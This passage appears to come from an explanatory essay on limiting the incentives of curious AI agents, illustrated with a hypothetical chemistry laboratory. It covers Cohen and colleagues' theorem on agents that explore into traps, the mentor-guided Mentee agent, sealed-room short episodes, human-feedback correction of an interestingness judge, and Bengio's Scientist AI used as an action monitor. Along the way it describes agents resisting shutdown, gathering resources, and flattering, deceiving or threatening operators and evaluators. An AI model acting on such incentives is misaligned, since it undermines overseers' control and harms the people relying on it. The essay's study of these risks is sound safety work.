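This limit removes the lasting incentive to watch noise or invent puzzles, since the bonus for doing so cancels out, but it leaves every incentive that comes from the task itself. A system searching for a catalyst still has the same incentive to avoid being switched off. Subtracting the bonuses at the end of an episode could add another, because a system that could stop the episode from ending would keep its bonuses.

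The method also loses the main advantage of internal criteria, which is that nobody has to assign a task. Without an external reward, every policy is equally good because the bonus always cancels out.

### Why exploring everything is fatal

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but doesn't make the system safe while it is learning. Some mistakes are permanent, and a system that has to learn about everything will eventually make one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a version of this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

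The theorem concerns agents that eventually act as well as possible in every environment a computer could simulate. Let $V^\pi(h)$ be the reward that an agent with policy $\pi$ can expect after a history $h$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $V^*(h)$ be the most that any policy could expect from there. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

$$V^*(h)-V^\pi(h)\to 0$$

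with probability 1 as time goes on. This is a weak requirement in one respect. The comparison starts from wherever the agent is now, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if nothing it could do would help.

The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximum reward forever. Under these assumptions, every event eventually happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. Since the agent's destruction is one such event, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can no longer harm itself can't do much else.

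Suppose the laboratory system heats a sealed vessel to a dangerous temperature ten times and then gives up. In some conceivable world that matches everything the system has seen, the eleventh attempt brings maximum reward forever. A system that never tries again would fail in that world, so to be optimal in every environment it has to make the eleventh attempt. The same argument applies to the twelfth. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the system, its chance of surviving is at most about 37% over 100 attempts and 0.004% over 1,000.

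The theorem covers two agents, BayesExp and Inq, that explore by seeking information gain. Agents using that criterion resisted the delusion box and have reason to avoid known traps. But an agent that must rule out every possibility can't treat any danger as certain, so it keeps testing things that are probably traps.

An agent can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring once it no longer expects exploration to be worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly, but sensibly never tested the idea. Designers can also rule out some environments in advance, since the theorem applies only to agents that treat every computable environment as possible. And because the theorem is about the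 long run, it can't be used to predict when a particular system will come to harm.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. When exploration seems worthwhile, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise, Mentee does whatever it expects to bring the most reward. The mentor must avoid disasters but doesn't have to be good at the task.

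The chance that Mentee hands over control at a given step depends on how much it expects to learn from the mentor:

$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,V_{m,k}\Big\}.$$

Here $V_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from letting the mentor act for $m$ steps. This includes information about the mentor's habits as well as about the world. The formula leaves out any $k$ that would reach back before the start of the run. The constant $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee asks for help. The fractions in front add up to 1, so the sum is never more than 1.

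Mentee begins with limited uncertainty, so it can learn only a limited amount this way. Cohen and colleagues proved that its chance of asking for help therefore falls to zero over time, and that its reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The proof assumes that Mentee gives little weight to the very distant future.

Mentee was tested in a 10×10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that usually gave a reward of 1. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and falling into one meant a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, including BayesExp and Inq. Those three agents kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor act in about 7% of steps.

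In the laboratory, chemists would choose the experiments whose results the system couldn't predict well. This would remove the system's incentive to run dangerous experiments for the information they might yield. The system would use information gain only to decide when to ask for help, not to decide what to do to get an answer.

But Mentee still plans to get reward, so it keeps the incentives to survive and gather resources. It can also fall into a trap while it isn't exploring, if it wrongly predicts that an untried action is safe. The proof covers reward and requests for help, and Cohen and colleagues don't claim that the agent is safe overall. A mentor is also expensive, and in a new area of chemistry even an expert may not know where the traps are.

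### Short episodes in a sealed room

Mentee's remaining incentives come from planning ahead, which designers can limit directly. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proposed an agent that maximizes only the reward from the current episode. A human operator sits with the agent's computer in a sealed room. The operator reads the agent's messages and gives it rewards, and opening the door ends the episode.

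The agent can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it can't earn any more reward in that episode. It therefore has no reason to seek money, allies or control of other computers. This setup limits the agent more than a short horizon alone would. A system with a one-day horizon and an internet connection could still have reason to take over another computer in the morning to earn more reward by the evening.

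The difficulty is making the agent understand its situation correctly. Suppose it has always received exactly the reward that the operator typed in. It could conclude that its reward depends on what the operator types, or on something in the outside world after the episode that has so far always agreed with the typing. Both theories fit the data, but the second would give it a reason to influence the outside world.

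The proposal therefore gives less weight to theories that need more memory to compute. A theory of the room alone should need less memory than one that also includes the world outside. If this assumption holds and the penalty is large enough, the agent will almost certainly settle on a theory that gives it no ambitions outside the room. The agent also leaves exploration to a human, and its reward is proven to reach at least human level eventually. These results are asymptotic, so the agent could still hold a dangerous theory early on. The agent is also idealized and would take far too much computation to run.

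In the laboratory, this limit would remove the agent's reason to resist a shutdown after the episode or to gather resources outside the room. The agent would still have a reason to flatter, deceive or threaten the operator during the episode if doing so brought more reward. It would also have no reason to care what happens after the door opens, so it would lose nothing if a recipe that looked excellent to the operator led to an explosion a week later.

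Short episodes also limit what the system can do. It could suggest a catalyst or analyze old data, but it couldn't run a month-long experiment in a sealed room. Designers could give it a larger laboratory and longer episodes, but either change would let it influence more before an episode ends.

### Correcting the judge of what is interesting

An interestingness model needs another kind of limit, because a planner could learn to exploit the model's mistakes. The OMNI paper suggests correcting its model with human feedback. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether models of human preferences, which have helped train agents on fixed tasks, could also guide open-ended search.

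One common method shows people two results and asks which is better. A model gives each result a score, $r_a$ and $r_b$, and predicts the probability that people will prefer the first:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}.$$

If two results have equal scores, the model predicts that people will choose each one half the time, and if the scores differ by 2, it predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring result about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices. If the laboratory's model gave high scores to a thousand slight variations on one mixture, chemists could rate them lower, and the model would learn to score similar variations lower.

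The correction has to continue because the system keeps reaching areas that the earlier comparisons didn't cover. People can't check everything, so they would probably concentrate on results the model is uncertain about. That would miss results the model is confidently wrong about, so they should also check some results at random.

Human feedback can reduce a model's incentive to produce repetitive or disastrous work, if people recognize it as such. The model still has an incentive to impress the judge, and now also the people who train the judge. Sheth and colleagues point out that language models can learn to mislead their evaluators. They also describe a slower danger, in which people's values gradually adapt to what the system produces. The model and the chemists might then agree more every year only because the chemists had changed. Having a separate laboratory repeat some experiments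 would help catch invented results but wouldn't show whether the chemists' taste had drifted.

### Answering questions without pursuing goals

The most radical limit is to build a system that estimates what is worth learning but never acts on the estimate. Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One of the system's two main parts generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Neither is meant to have goals of its own.

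A curious agent that gives two theories equal probability has a reason to run the experiment that would distinguish between them, whereas Scientist AI would report that each theory has a probability of 50%. If chemists asked which experiment would best distinguish between the theories, it could estimate the information gain from each experiment, and the chemists would decide whether to run any of them. An experiment that exposed people to a poison might score highest, but the system would have no reason to get it approved.

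Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI to supervise agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and other software would block the action if the probability was above a threshold. This resembles Sheth and colleagues' risk threshold, except that the system would make a new estimate for each action. Considering many theories should help, because the estimate would reflect a danger implied by one well-supported theory even if another theory fit the data equally well.

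If the design works as intended, the system has no incentive of its own to survive, gather resources or control people, since it would gain nothing from any particular outcome. The hard part is making sure that it has no hidden goals. A system rewarded during training for influencing the world could learn to choose its answers for their effects. Scientist AI would instead be trained to give accurate probabilities. But answers can affect events unintentionally, as when a forecast of a bank's collapse leads customers to withdraw their money. Questions should therefore be worded so that the system estimates what would happen if its answer had no influence.

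The limit also does not change the incentives of the people who use the system. Someone could write a short program that repeatedly queried the system for the action that would bring the most learning progress and then carried it out. The program and the system together would form an agent with the incentives of a curious planner, even though the system alone had none.

The 2025 paper is a research plan. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop the system it proposes, with about $30 million in initial funding. LawZero's first aim was to demonstrate the method, so that governments, donors or AI companies might pay to train a version as large as the leading models. Even if it succeeds, people can use the system's answers only as fast as they can read them and carry out the experiments. Companies that want faster results will have a reason to let an agent do both.
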